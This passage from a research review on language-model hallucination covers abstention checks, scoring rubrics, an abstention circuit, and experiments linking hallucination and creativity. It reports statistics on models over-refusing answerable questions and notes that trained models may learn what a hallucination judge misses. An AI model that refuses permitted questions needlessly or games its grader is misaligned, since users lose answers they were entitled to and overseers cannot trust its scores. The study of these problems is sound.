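The check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors but only about a third of Claude's, perhaps because Claude was already declining about a third of the questions. For anyone who considers giving a wrong answer at least as bad as withholding a right one, the check is worth using on all four models. But a developer judged on accuracy alone would lose between 3 and 13 points by adopting it.

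The researchers then repeated the test with the rubric stated in the prompt, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These are the scores without and with the check:

| Model | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
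| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 at penalty 0 when not stated; 0.46 → 0.47 when stated | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column gives both versions for Claude because stating the rubric made a large difference there. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it always to make its best guess, so it could correctly answer roughly a quarter of the questions it had been declining. Claude therefore lost more correct answers by abstaining than GPT-5-mini did.

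With the rubric stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics give developers a consistent reason to adopt the check, whereas ordinary accuracy scores discourage it. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so at zero the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gain at zero therefore comes from having two attempts and doesn't show that models could abstain without losing correct answers.

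At a penalty of 1, stating the rubric alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. The check raised the score about as much with the rubric hidden, but it required two answers and a judgment per question instead of one answer.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rubric. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, so the models answered many questions on which they should have abstained. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not enough.

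The researchers used default settings, did no tuning, and did not adjust for how much each model cost to run, so the tables are poor evidence that one company's model is more honest than another's. Comparing each model with itself gives much stronger evidence, because it uses the same questions and the same pair of answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. In ordinary conversation, the model has to infer how much an error would matter, and these tests don't measure that.

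### Where the decision to answer is made

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out why they answer questions they should decline. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions. Half the questions in each set were unanswerable.

Nguyen and colleagues measured each model's inclination to answer before it produced any text. A model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and subtracted the highest score among them from the highest score among all other tokens. If this difference, called the margin, is positive, the model is inclined to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered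 or abstained.

The margin is useful because it is a sum of positive and negative contributions from the model's components. These components are the attention heads in each layer, which move information between tokens, and a sublayer in each layer that processes the information at each token.

To find the components that mattered, Nguyen and colleagues attached to each candidate an adjustable gate that could turn down its output. They set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates to open in one run and to close in another. Most of the relevant gates resisted one pressure or the other, while the irrelevant ones followed it. The components that resisted made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%. The researchers call them the commit-abstain circuit.

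Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. On a typical unanswerable question, the tendency to answer grows through the first 80% or so of the layers. Later layers then counteract it, but often too weakly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, refusal is the default and features for familiar names suppress it.

The labels for the two groups are approximate. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, because those components also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

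### How far false answers fell

The researchers next tried strengthening the abstention components. They did this on the unanswerable questions that each model had been inclined to answer, and multiplied the components' output by up to three. The table gives the share of all unanswerable questions that each model was still inclined to answer:

| Model | Before | At three times the strength | Relative fall |
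|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 61% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 32% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 6% |

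The effect was large in the Qwen and Phi models and very small in both Gemma models. Multiplying by 100 or 1,000 didn't eliminate false answers in any model, and in most it undid nearly all of the improvement. Strengthening the other group by the same amounts nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals in most models. These models seem easier to push into answering than into abstaining.

On average, the intervention reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, it caused almost one unnecessary refusal for every false answer it prevented. The study didn't check whether the models' answers to answerable questions were right, so the number of correct answers lost is unknown.

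A second method did better. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier that used the circuit's contributions to decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and unnecessary refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit gave almost no improvement, so the circuit seems to carry useful information. The original classifier also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not been trained on.

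Most of this gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The published figures imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% on average, and that they rose slightly in four of the ten models. A developer more concerned about false answers could set a stricter threshold, but would lose some of the recovered answers.

Some of the answers this study counts as false are also debatable. In one example, Ministral 3B was given a passage stating that many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures were not returned to parliament in an election, and was asked whose key figures were returned. The dataset marks the question as unanswerable, so the researchers counted the model's reply that Labour's key figures did not return as a failure to abstain. But the reply corrects the mistaken premise and would probably help the user more than a refusal.

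### Missing text and misleading text

Retrieval is the main alternative to abstention, since a system that looks up an answer may not need to decline. Retrieval can fail because the necessary text is missing or because the model misreads the text. The question sets in the circuit study help separate these failures because they involve no search engine and so test only what a model does with the text it receives.

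In MuSiQue, a question requires several documents and one of them has been removed. In SQuAD 2.0, the model gets a passage on the right subject, with a question that looks as if the passage should answer it but doesn't. The third set, KUQ, supplies no text and asks about things nobody knows, such as future events. These are averages over the ten models, without any intervention:

| Question set | What is wrong | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
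|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | A document is missing | 10% | 42% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage is misleading | 39% | 22% |
| KUQ | No answer is known | 33% | 24% |

The models were almost four times as likely to give an unsupported answer when the passage looked relevant as when a document was missing. General caution explains part of the difference, because on MuSiQue the models also declined 42% of the questions they could have answered. But the margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions better on MuSiQue, so caution doesn't explain all of the difference.

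Irrelevant text is not always so harmful. On HotpotQA, where other passages replace the ones that contain the answer, the models' own decisions were correct between 82% and 92% of the time. Text that closely matches the wording of a question without answering it may be more harmful, and search engines are likely to return such text.

Getting a model to abstain can be even harder when its sources conflict. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, ten from each of five categories. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered 3 of the 10 questions whose supplied text was related but lacked the answer, and all 10 of the questions with two contradictory sources.

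The paper compares instructing the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient with using a "gate" outside the model to block poorly supported answers. The gate sends the model the question three times, sends it a reworded version, and measures how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. Each of these three checks produces a score, and the system abstains if their average is below 0.45.

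| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

These figures are the shares of all 50 questions that a model answered when it should have abstained or, in one GPT-3.5-turbo case, answered wrongly. Nearly all of the improvement came from the instruction. Adding the gate made no difference for two of the models and prevented one error for the third. But the instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten answerable questions, whereas the gate alone blocked none.

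A consistency check can't detect that a model has ignored conflicting evidence. When sources conflicted, the gate let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, in words that appeared in the text, so the answers scored well on all three signals.

In another test of 100 questions with no supplied text, the gate blocked at least 98% of answers from every model. But that test counts any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it can't measure how many correct answers the gate would block. The paper used so few questions and such old models that it is better evidence of how a gate can fail than of how well one works.

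### What abstention leaves uncorrected

Liu and colleagues object that abstention can suppress false output without correcting the wrong picture of the world behind it. For example, the agent that overlooks a Submit button can admit that it is stuck and still not know the button is there. In their view, training a model to abstain changes how it expresses what it has learned, and improving what it has learned is a separate task.

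The results for OpenAI's two small models support this. When both had to guess, they were right about equally often, at 21.8% and 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate when guessing was not required therefore came from declining to answer, and there is little sign that it could answer more questions correctly. When it declines, users still have to find the answer elsewhere, but they know that they need to.

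The objection has less force when the model already has the information it needs to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues describe the errors they studied as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the models' internal activity partly distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones even when the models answered both. Making such a model abstain brings its output closer to what it already represents internally.

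Abstention helps least when a model is confident in a false answer. A model that has learned that Apollo 11 lifted off from Texas may answer "Texas" both times, pass the consistency check, and be confident enough to answer even when a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9. After the check, the four large models still answered 9% to 20% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Correcting those errors requires new information, either from further training or from a document that the model must read correctly.

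## Experiments on hallucination and creativity

A model that makes up a court case and one that makes up a plot are both writing things that no document supports, so methods that discourage the first might also discourage the second. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats this link as settled. It lists creativity among four sources of hallucination and holds that whatever lets a model write creatively necessarily makes hallucination more likely. It gives the example of temperature, where low settings produce accurate but repetitive text and high settings produce varied text with more errors.

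Temperature is weak evidence that hallucination and creativity are necessarily linked, because it acts on all unlikely tokens alike, whether they form a fresh image in a poem or the wrong launch site for Apollo 11. A more selective control might change one without affecting the other. Several groups have run relevant experiments, and their results depend heavily on how they scored creativity.

### How researchers score creativity

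Psychologists often follow J. P. Guilford in separating convergent thinking, which finds a correct solution, from divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas. Most of the scores in these experiments are meant to measure divergent thinking, and all of them are based on what a model wrote, whereas breadth in the proofs is a formal property.

| Score | What raises it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
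| Surprise | Big changes of meaning from one sentence to the next | Whether the changes make sense |
| Variety | Few repeated phrases | Whether the ideas are new |
| Constraints met | A coherent story that follows many instructions | Originality |
| New techniques | Programming methods that no human solution used | Whether the program works |
| Unusual uses | Uses of a common object that depart from its normal one | Whether anyone would want to use it that way |
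| Unrelated words | A list of words with very different meanings | Everything beyond single words |

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, rely mainly on surprise. A program represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers. For a story of n sentences, it then calculates

surprise = 2/(n − 1) × (sum of the distances between each sentence and the one before it)

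The distance between "Ada lit the lamp" and the next sentence is small if that sentence is "She polished the lens". It should be larger for "The sea had gone", which might begin a good story, but it would also be large for "Interest rates fell in Peru", which would only puzzle the reader. Earlier work found that surprise agrees well with experts' judgments of creativity, but that agreement may not hold once researchers alter the model that writes the stories.

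Variety is easier to calculate by hand. The program finds what share of the two-word runs in a text are distinct, does the same for three-word and four-word runs, and multiplies the three shares. "The lamp was lit and the lamp was bright" has eight two-word runs, six of them distinct, because "the lamp" and "lamp was" both occur twice. Six of its seven three-word runs are distinct, as are all six of its four-word runs. The score is 6/8 × 6/7 × 6/6, or about 0.64. The same nine words jumbled could score 1.

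### Three mitigation methods, two kinds of task

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected that methods for reducing hallucination would generally make models less creative. They tested three. The first, Chain of Verification, has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft.
3. It answers those questions and turns the answers into recommendations.
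4. It writes a final version.

If the draft says that Apollo 11 lifted off from Texas, the second step might produce the question "Where did Apollo 11 lift off?", which the model may answer correctly when it answers that question alone.

The second method is DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result determines the next token. But a program can also read off what an earlier layer would have predicted. At each token, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last one's, and subtracts the earlier layer's scores from the last layer's. This has the same effect as dividing one set of probabilities by the other and rescaling. In this invented example, it changes the most likely answer:

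| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Last ÷ earlier | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 76% |
| Texas | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 19% |
| California | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 5% |

The idea is that later layers contribute more of the factual knowledge, so a token whose probability grew through the layers is more trustworthy than one that was already likely in the early layers.

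The third method is retrieval. The system searched a collection of coding tutorials, documentation and solutions, and added the three best matches to the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues ran these methods on 199 programming-contest problems, each with up to five bans on particular techniques. The divergent score is the share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of the roughly 30 human solutions. They also tested Chain of Verification and DoLa on story writing, where a model revises a basic story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints and the divergent score is variety. They left retrieval out of the story test because there was no obvious collection to search. The table shows how far each method moved the divergent score from the same model's score without it:

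| Model | Verification, programs | Verification, stories | DoLa, programs | DoLa, stories | Retrieval, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Up to +12.5% | +5% to +8% | −2.5% to −1% | Down to −8% | −3% to +1.5% |
| Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | +5% to +8% | −1% to −0.5% | −3% to −2% | Down to −5% |
| Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | About +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −3% to −2% | −2.5% to +2.5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | Not tested | −1% to −0.5% | Not tested | −0.5% to +1.5% |

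A fifth model, Llama 70B, was tested only on programming. DoLa lowered its score by 0.5% to 1%, and retrieval raised it by at most 3%. The convergent scores, which measure whether programs are correct and stories are coherent, and whether they obey the constraints, hardly changed under any method.

So the expectation was wrong for Chain of Verification and roughly right for DoLa. The effects are small, however. They are percentage changes relative to the original score, so if 20% of a model's techniques were new originally, the largest gain in the table would raise that to 22.5%. Under all three methods, some of Mistral's programming results rose and others fell.

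Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft stops a model from settling on its first idea, as it seems to do for people, but they did not test this explanation. For the stories, length is another possible explanation. Long texts repeat more phrases than short ones, so a revision that trimmed a story would raise its variety score without adding an idea. The retrieval result may also not generalize. The contest problems are written as short narratives while the collection consists of technical documents, and the researchers suspect that the search often returned nothing useful. A search that found unfamiliar techniques might raise the score.

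A more basic gap is that the paper reports no measure of hallucination for any of these runs. The researchers chose the three methods because earlier studies had found that they reduce false statements. But this experiment can't show whether Chain of Verification made these models more truthful as well as more varied, or how much accuracy DoLa gained while reducing variety. On the story task, it is unclear what would count as a hallucination, other than a contradiction of the constraints or of the story itself.

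In a follow-up, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activity in each layer, whether a model was about to write a program with unusual techniques. Early layers gave the best predictions. This could explain DoLa's effect, because the predictions that DoLa subtracts come from earlier layers. They then kept DoLa's subtraction but also boosted the five layers that best predicted creativity and suppressed the five that predicted it worst. Divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent scores did not fall. Again they did not test the models on factual questions, so the adjustment may have undone any improvement DoLa makes to accuracy.

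### Switching off the components that matter for stories

Glazer and colleagues measured factual accuracy and creativity in the same models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also intervened inside the models, which gives better evidence of a common cause than a correlation between the two scores.

Their first method was ablation, which means disabling a component to find out what it contributes. Each component of a model adds to a running list of numbers that represents the current token. Setting a component's contribution to zero can disrupt everything after it, so the researchers replaced the contribution with its average over a reference set of text. The component then still adds something typical but no longer responds to the text being processed. They treated every attention head as one component and split each layer's processing sublayer into quarters, because ablating a whole sublayer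 damaged the model too much.

The researchers ablated each component in turn and recorded how much the scores of the model's stories fell on two tests, one measuring surprise and the other scored by GPT-4. They combined the two rankings to find the ten components that mattered most for creativity in each model. They then ablated these ten, one at a time, while the model answered 2,000 questions each from two factual tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For comparison, they ablated 200 randomly chosen components.

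Ablating several of the creativity components raised factual accuracy by far more than ablating random ones did, on both tests and in both models. The answers did not get noticeably shorter, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. For example, Qwen originally answered that the 2006 football World Cup took place in Italy, which won the tournament. Ablating any one of three components changed the answer to Germany, the actual host.

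The paper reports only those members of each top ten whose gains stood out from those of the random components, which makes the result look stronger. If standing out meant beating 95% of random components, ten components with no special connection to facts would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Luck is unlikely to explain several successes on two sets of questions, but the unreported members of the ten may have made no difference or lowered accuracy. The paper therefore found that some components important for stories also promote wrong answers, but it did not establish this for creative components in general.

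Hallucination here also means only a short answer that doesn't match the expected one, and some of these answers were not false. Qwen said "clothing" when asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, and this was marked wrong until an ablation changed the answer to "skirt". When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, it gave the year, 1645, instead of the expected "1640s". Ablation improved such answers by making them the kind the question called for, but a user would not have called the original answers hallucinations.

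### Steering toward and away from creativity

The second method was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. To find the pattern, Glazer and colleagues gave each model 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". For each set, they used one prompt to request an original short story that avoided the obvious plot, in this case filling up a vehicle, and another to request a straightforward one. They averaged the activity in one layer over each story, then subtracted the average for the straightforward stories from the average for the original ones. The difference is the pattern, which is a direction in the space of possible activity.

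At each token the model writes, the researchers add this direction multiplied by a number. A positive number pushes the model toward creative writing and a negative one pushes it away. These are some of the results for TriviaQA accuracy and for surprise in stories:

| Steering strength | Llama, correct | Llama, surprise | Qwen, correct | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
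| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

In both models, the two scores move in opposite directions from one end of the range to the other. The accuracy gains from negative steering are the more convincing part of this result, because almost any strong interference could make a model's answers worse, but few kinds would improve them.

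The trade-off between accuracy and surprise varies greatly with steering strength, though. At a strength of −1, Qwen gained 4.5 points of accuracy, compared with 5 at −2, and lost only a third as much surprise. At +1, it lost 7.5 points of accuracy and its stories became no more surprising. A developer who knew these results would choose −1 over no steering for a factual assistant, and would have no reason to use +1.

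The direction may represent avoiding the obvious rather than creativity, because the creative prompts told the models to avoid the obvious and the plain ones didn't. A model pushed to avoid the obvious will write less predictable stories, but it will also do badly at trivia, where the obvious answer is usually right. The direction also affected other creative tasks. Steering Llama toward creativity raised its score for unusual uses of objects from 19.3 to 28.6, and steering away lowered it to 16.2, but that task also rewards avoiding the obvious.

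The researchers built a second direction, from correct answers to wrong ones, using 500 TriviaQA questions. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. In both models, the activity associated with creative stories therefore resembles the activity associated with wrong answers but is not identical to it.

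As a control, they compared both directions with a third, from negative to positive film reviews, which should be unrelated to either. In Llama, its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 and to the hallucination direction −0.13, both fairly close to zero, as hoped. In Qwen, the figures were −0.46 and −0.39. The paper accurately describes the control as "near zero or negative" but doesn't address the size of the Qwen figures. If a supposedly unrelated direction can reach −0.46 in Qwen, sizeable similarities may be fairly common there, and 0.74 is less remarkable than it seems, so Llama's result is easier to trust.

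Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from how current models represent text, not from prompts or settings. They acknowledge that they tested only two models of similar size, and that longer answers or subtler errors might behave differently. The location of the shared mechanism is also unsettled. The components that Glazer and colleagues illustrate are in layers 10 to 17, around the middle of both models, while Banerjee and colleagues found the best predictors of creative programs in early layers.

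### Layers, prompts and storytelling

In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) took answers directly from the intermediate layers of four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used trivia and search questions with at least three accepted answers, and collected 50 answers per question from each layer. They measured hallucination as the share of answers that were wrong, and creativity as the number of correct answers with distinct meanings. Both increased when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, and the researchers concluded that creativity always comes with hallucination.

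Their definition of creativity is narrow, as they acknowledge. Alternative accepted answers to a trivia question are often different names for the same thing, such as the Kiel Canal and the Nord-Ostsee-Kanal. A model that uses both names shows that it knows a synonym, which is little evidence of creativity.

He and colleagues also compared layers, and their results suggest that hallucination and creativity don't always increase together. They scored each layer by weighting accuracy and variety equally. Across temperatures, the best balance came at layer 8 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and layer 4 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version, so the final layer was not always the best place to stop. In Llama 3 8B, the best layer was layer 30 of 32, and they recommend stopping much earlier only because it saves computation.

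In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked six models for new ideas on 100 open-ended problems in ten scientific fields. Other language models rated each answer from 1 to 5 for originality, value and feasibility. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility, and as a "defective" one if it had factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles. Most answers were neither. The researchers compared a strict prompt that demanded factual accuracy, the same prompt with retrieved background material, and a relaxed prompt that encouraged innovation.

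| Model | Intelligent: strict | With retrieval | Relaxed | Defective: strict | With retrieval | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 49.0% | 71.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 9.8% | 22.2% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 7.9% | 18.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.0% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
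| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.2% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 4.5% |

Retrieval lowered both rates in every model, which is consistent with a trade-off. The relaxed prompt raised the first and lowered the second in every model, which could not happen under a fixed trade-off. Yang and colleagues call the relation nonlinear but don't fit a curve. More plainly, the two rates sometimes move together and sometimes in opposite directions.

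The name "intelligent hallucination" is misleading because the scoring doesn't require an answer to be false or unsupported, so a sound and original proposal qualifies. The rate therefore measures how often a model produces good ideas, and the table shows, unsurprisingly, that a prompt can produce more good ideas and fewer errors at once. The relaxed prompt's one drawback was a slightly lower feasibility rating in all six models. The answers were also limited to 70 tokens, which leaves little room for factual mistakes, and the defective rates for the better models are based on very few defective answers. GPT-4o's rate, for example, fell from 1.3% to 0.5%, or from 13 answers in 1,000 to 5.

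Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, defend hallucinations on the ground that they resemble storytelling, which people use to make sense of things. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate how likely a text is to be a story, and call that probability narrativity. Then they applied it to replies from three sets of conversations that researchers had labeled for hallucination:

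| Conversations | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies were more like stories in all three datasets. But people wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. ChatGPT generated the hallucinations only in HaluEval, where the difference almost disappears. Much of the evidence may therefore reflect how people chat. For example, someone who is supposed to pass on facts about Paris might add "I went there with my sister last spring." The supplied facts don't support this small story, so annotators would rightly label it hallucinated even if the trip took place.

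Sui and colleagues also found that replies with higher narrativity were more coherent. The association is statistically clear because they had more than 65,000 replies, but it is tiny, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 on a scale from about 0, where narrativity doesn't help predict coherence, to 1. The study gives a reason to think that some hallucinated text is pleasant to read, but it doesn't show that a model has to hallucinate to tell a story.

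### Training for accuracy and for writing

The steering and ablation results come from models that were not trained further for the experiments. Further training could strengthen or weaken the link between creativity and hallucination, so training experiments would better test whether the two are inseparable.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that the side effects of training against hallucination depend on how the reward is designed. They trained Qwen3 models on their own answers and checked each answer against web pages. One reward rose with the share of an answer's claims that were correct. The other was 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3% and lowered a general measure of answer quality by 1.4%. The graded reward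 reduced hallucination less and lowered quality by 22.8%. The researchers think that partial credit gives a model more chance to improve its score by changing its style.

The model with the all-or-nothing reward also kept nearly the same number of correct claims in its long answers, so it had not simply learned to write less. But Chen and colleagues stopped training if any score for general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly guaranteed that any loss of ability would be small. They tested mathematics, code and following instructions, but not creativity.

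Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, did measure it. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3 4B, with different rewards. A second model marked any passage in an answer that the supplied text didn't support, and also judged the quality of the writing. In the combined method, an answer earned credit for good writing only if the second model had marked nothing in it. Training began with 95% creative-writing prompts and ended with 5%. The table gives the share of summaries and of answers to questions that contained a hallucination, and a score for creative writing:

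| Training | Summaries | Answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 |
| Against hallucination only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 |
| For writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 |
| Combined method | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence in any of these studies that suppressing hallucination can reduce creativity and that encouraging creativity can cause hallucination. Length probably explains part of the effect. The model trained only for writing produced increasingly long summaries, which gave it more chances to include something unsupported, while the one trained only against hallucination soon wrote shorter ones. On questions, training for writing slightly reduced the hallucination rate.

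Training for both accuracy and creative writing improved both scores. The combined method also did so in four other Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. So the starting model could become more accurate without becoming less creative. But a trade-off remained, since the model trained only for writing wrote much better stories than the one trained for both. Reversing the order of the prompts so that creative writing came last raised the writing score from 27.5 to 34.3, but it also raised the hallucination rate in summaries from 1.1% to 9.6%.

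Yu and colleagues point out that the same model supplied the reward during training and judged hallucination afterwards, so the trained models may partly have learned what that judge misses. They ran each experiment once. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a large model.

### Why a shared mechanism doesn't fix the price

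These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Glazer and colleagues present good evidence that, in two small models, some of the same machinery produces both stories and wrong answers. This implies that turning that machinery down for every request will reduce creativity somewhat, but developers don't need to do that. Glazer and colleagues suggest that future models could separate factual and creative modes, for example by routing requests differently. A system could steer the model away from creativity when a user asks who hosted the World Cup, and leave it unchanged when a novelist asks for a plot.

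Other mitigations don't act directly on that mechanism. Chain of Verification gives the model extra steps to reconsider its answer, and in most of the tests it made the output more varied. A model that declines to answer a question about a stranger's birthday avoids making up a date that nobody wanted. Showing that creativity necessarily brings hallucination would require evidence that all such methods fail, and the experiments with prompts and training suggest otherwise.

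Switching between modes is harder when a single piece of writing has to be both inventive and correct. A historical novel needs made-up characters and real dates, and a scientific hypothesis has to go beyond current knowledge without contradicting it. Most of these studies measure accuracy on one task and creativity on another, so they can't show how a model handles the combination. Yang and colleagues come closest, because their judges rated the same short proposals for both originality and errors. People who use models for creative or scientific work face a harder version of the problem, because they have to find out which of the inventions are sound.

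Researchers have paid even less attention to consistency within a story. When a model gives a sister to Ada, the lighthouse keeper who is an only child, the surprise score may rise, and a trivia test will not detect the mistake. The story test that Banerjee and colleagues used does rate coherence. They combined that rating with the share of constraints met, and the combined score hardly changed under either Chain of Verification or DoLa.

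## Cases from use: invention that was checked and invention that was not

A novelist who asks a model for a plot wants it to make things up, but a lawyer who asks for precedents wants real ones. Scientists sometimes ask computers for new proteins or proofs, then test the results. The harm an invention does in these cases depends mainly on whether the user asked for it, whether it is marked as invented, and whether anyone checks it before relying on it.

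| Case | Requested? | Marked as invented? | Checked before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New protein | Yes | Yes, as a design to test | In a laboratory |
| New proof | Yes | No, it is presented as a proof | By a program, by readers, or not yet |
| Story | Yes | Yes | Usually no need |
| Explanation of a formula that doesn't exist | No | No | Only if the user is suspicious |
| Court case that never took place | No | No | Often only by the opponent or the judge |

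### Proteins that a network "hallucinated"

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A neural network called trRosetta takes the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, and predicts how far apart each pair will be after folding. It isn't a language model, but it was the basis of an early and well-tested use of deliberate hallucination. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, used it to search for sequences unrelated to those of natural proteins:

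1. They generated a random sequence and gave it to trRosetta. The predicted map of distances was almost featureless, since a random chain is unlikely to fold into one definite shape.
2. They changed the sequence at random and ran the prediction again.
3. They compared the new map with an average over all proteins. If the change made the map more distinctive, they kept it. They sometimes kept a change that made it less distinctive, so that the search wouldn't get stuck.
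4. They repeated this until the network predicted a definite shape.

The comparison in the third step uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each pair of amino acids, the network gives a probability pᵢ to each range of distances i. If qᵢ is the average probability of that range across proteins, then

divergence = sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all ranges

Suppose there are only three ranges, near, middle and far, with average probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A prediction that matches these exactly has a divergence of 0, while one of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a divergence of about 1.15. The search adds up these divergences over the whole protein and tries to raise the total.

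This score measures how definite the network's prediction is. It uses no measurement of the new protein, so a search could end with a sequence that has a definite predicted structure but doesn't fold. A chatbot that chose its answers this way would produce confident errors.

Laboratory testing made the method useful. Anishchenko and colleagues had bacteria produce 129 of the designs. According to the paper's abstract, 27 of them (21%) formed particles of uniform size and absorbed light in a way that fitted the predicted structure. The researchers worked out the full structures of three, which closely matched the predictions. A later review, *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, counts 62 of the 129 as successes, apparently by a looser standard. Comparing success rates for protein design therefore requires knowing what counted as a success,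 just as with hallucination rates.

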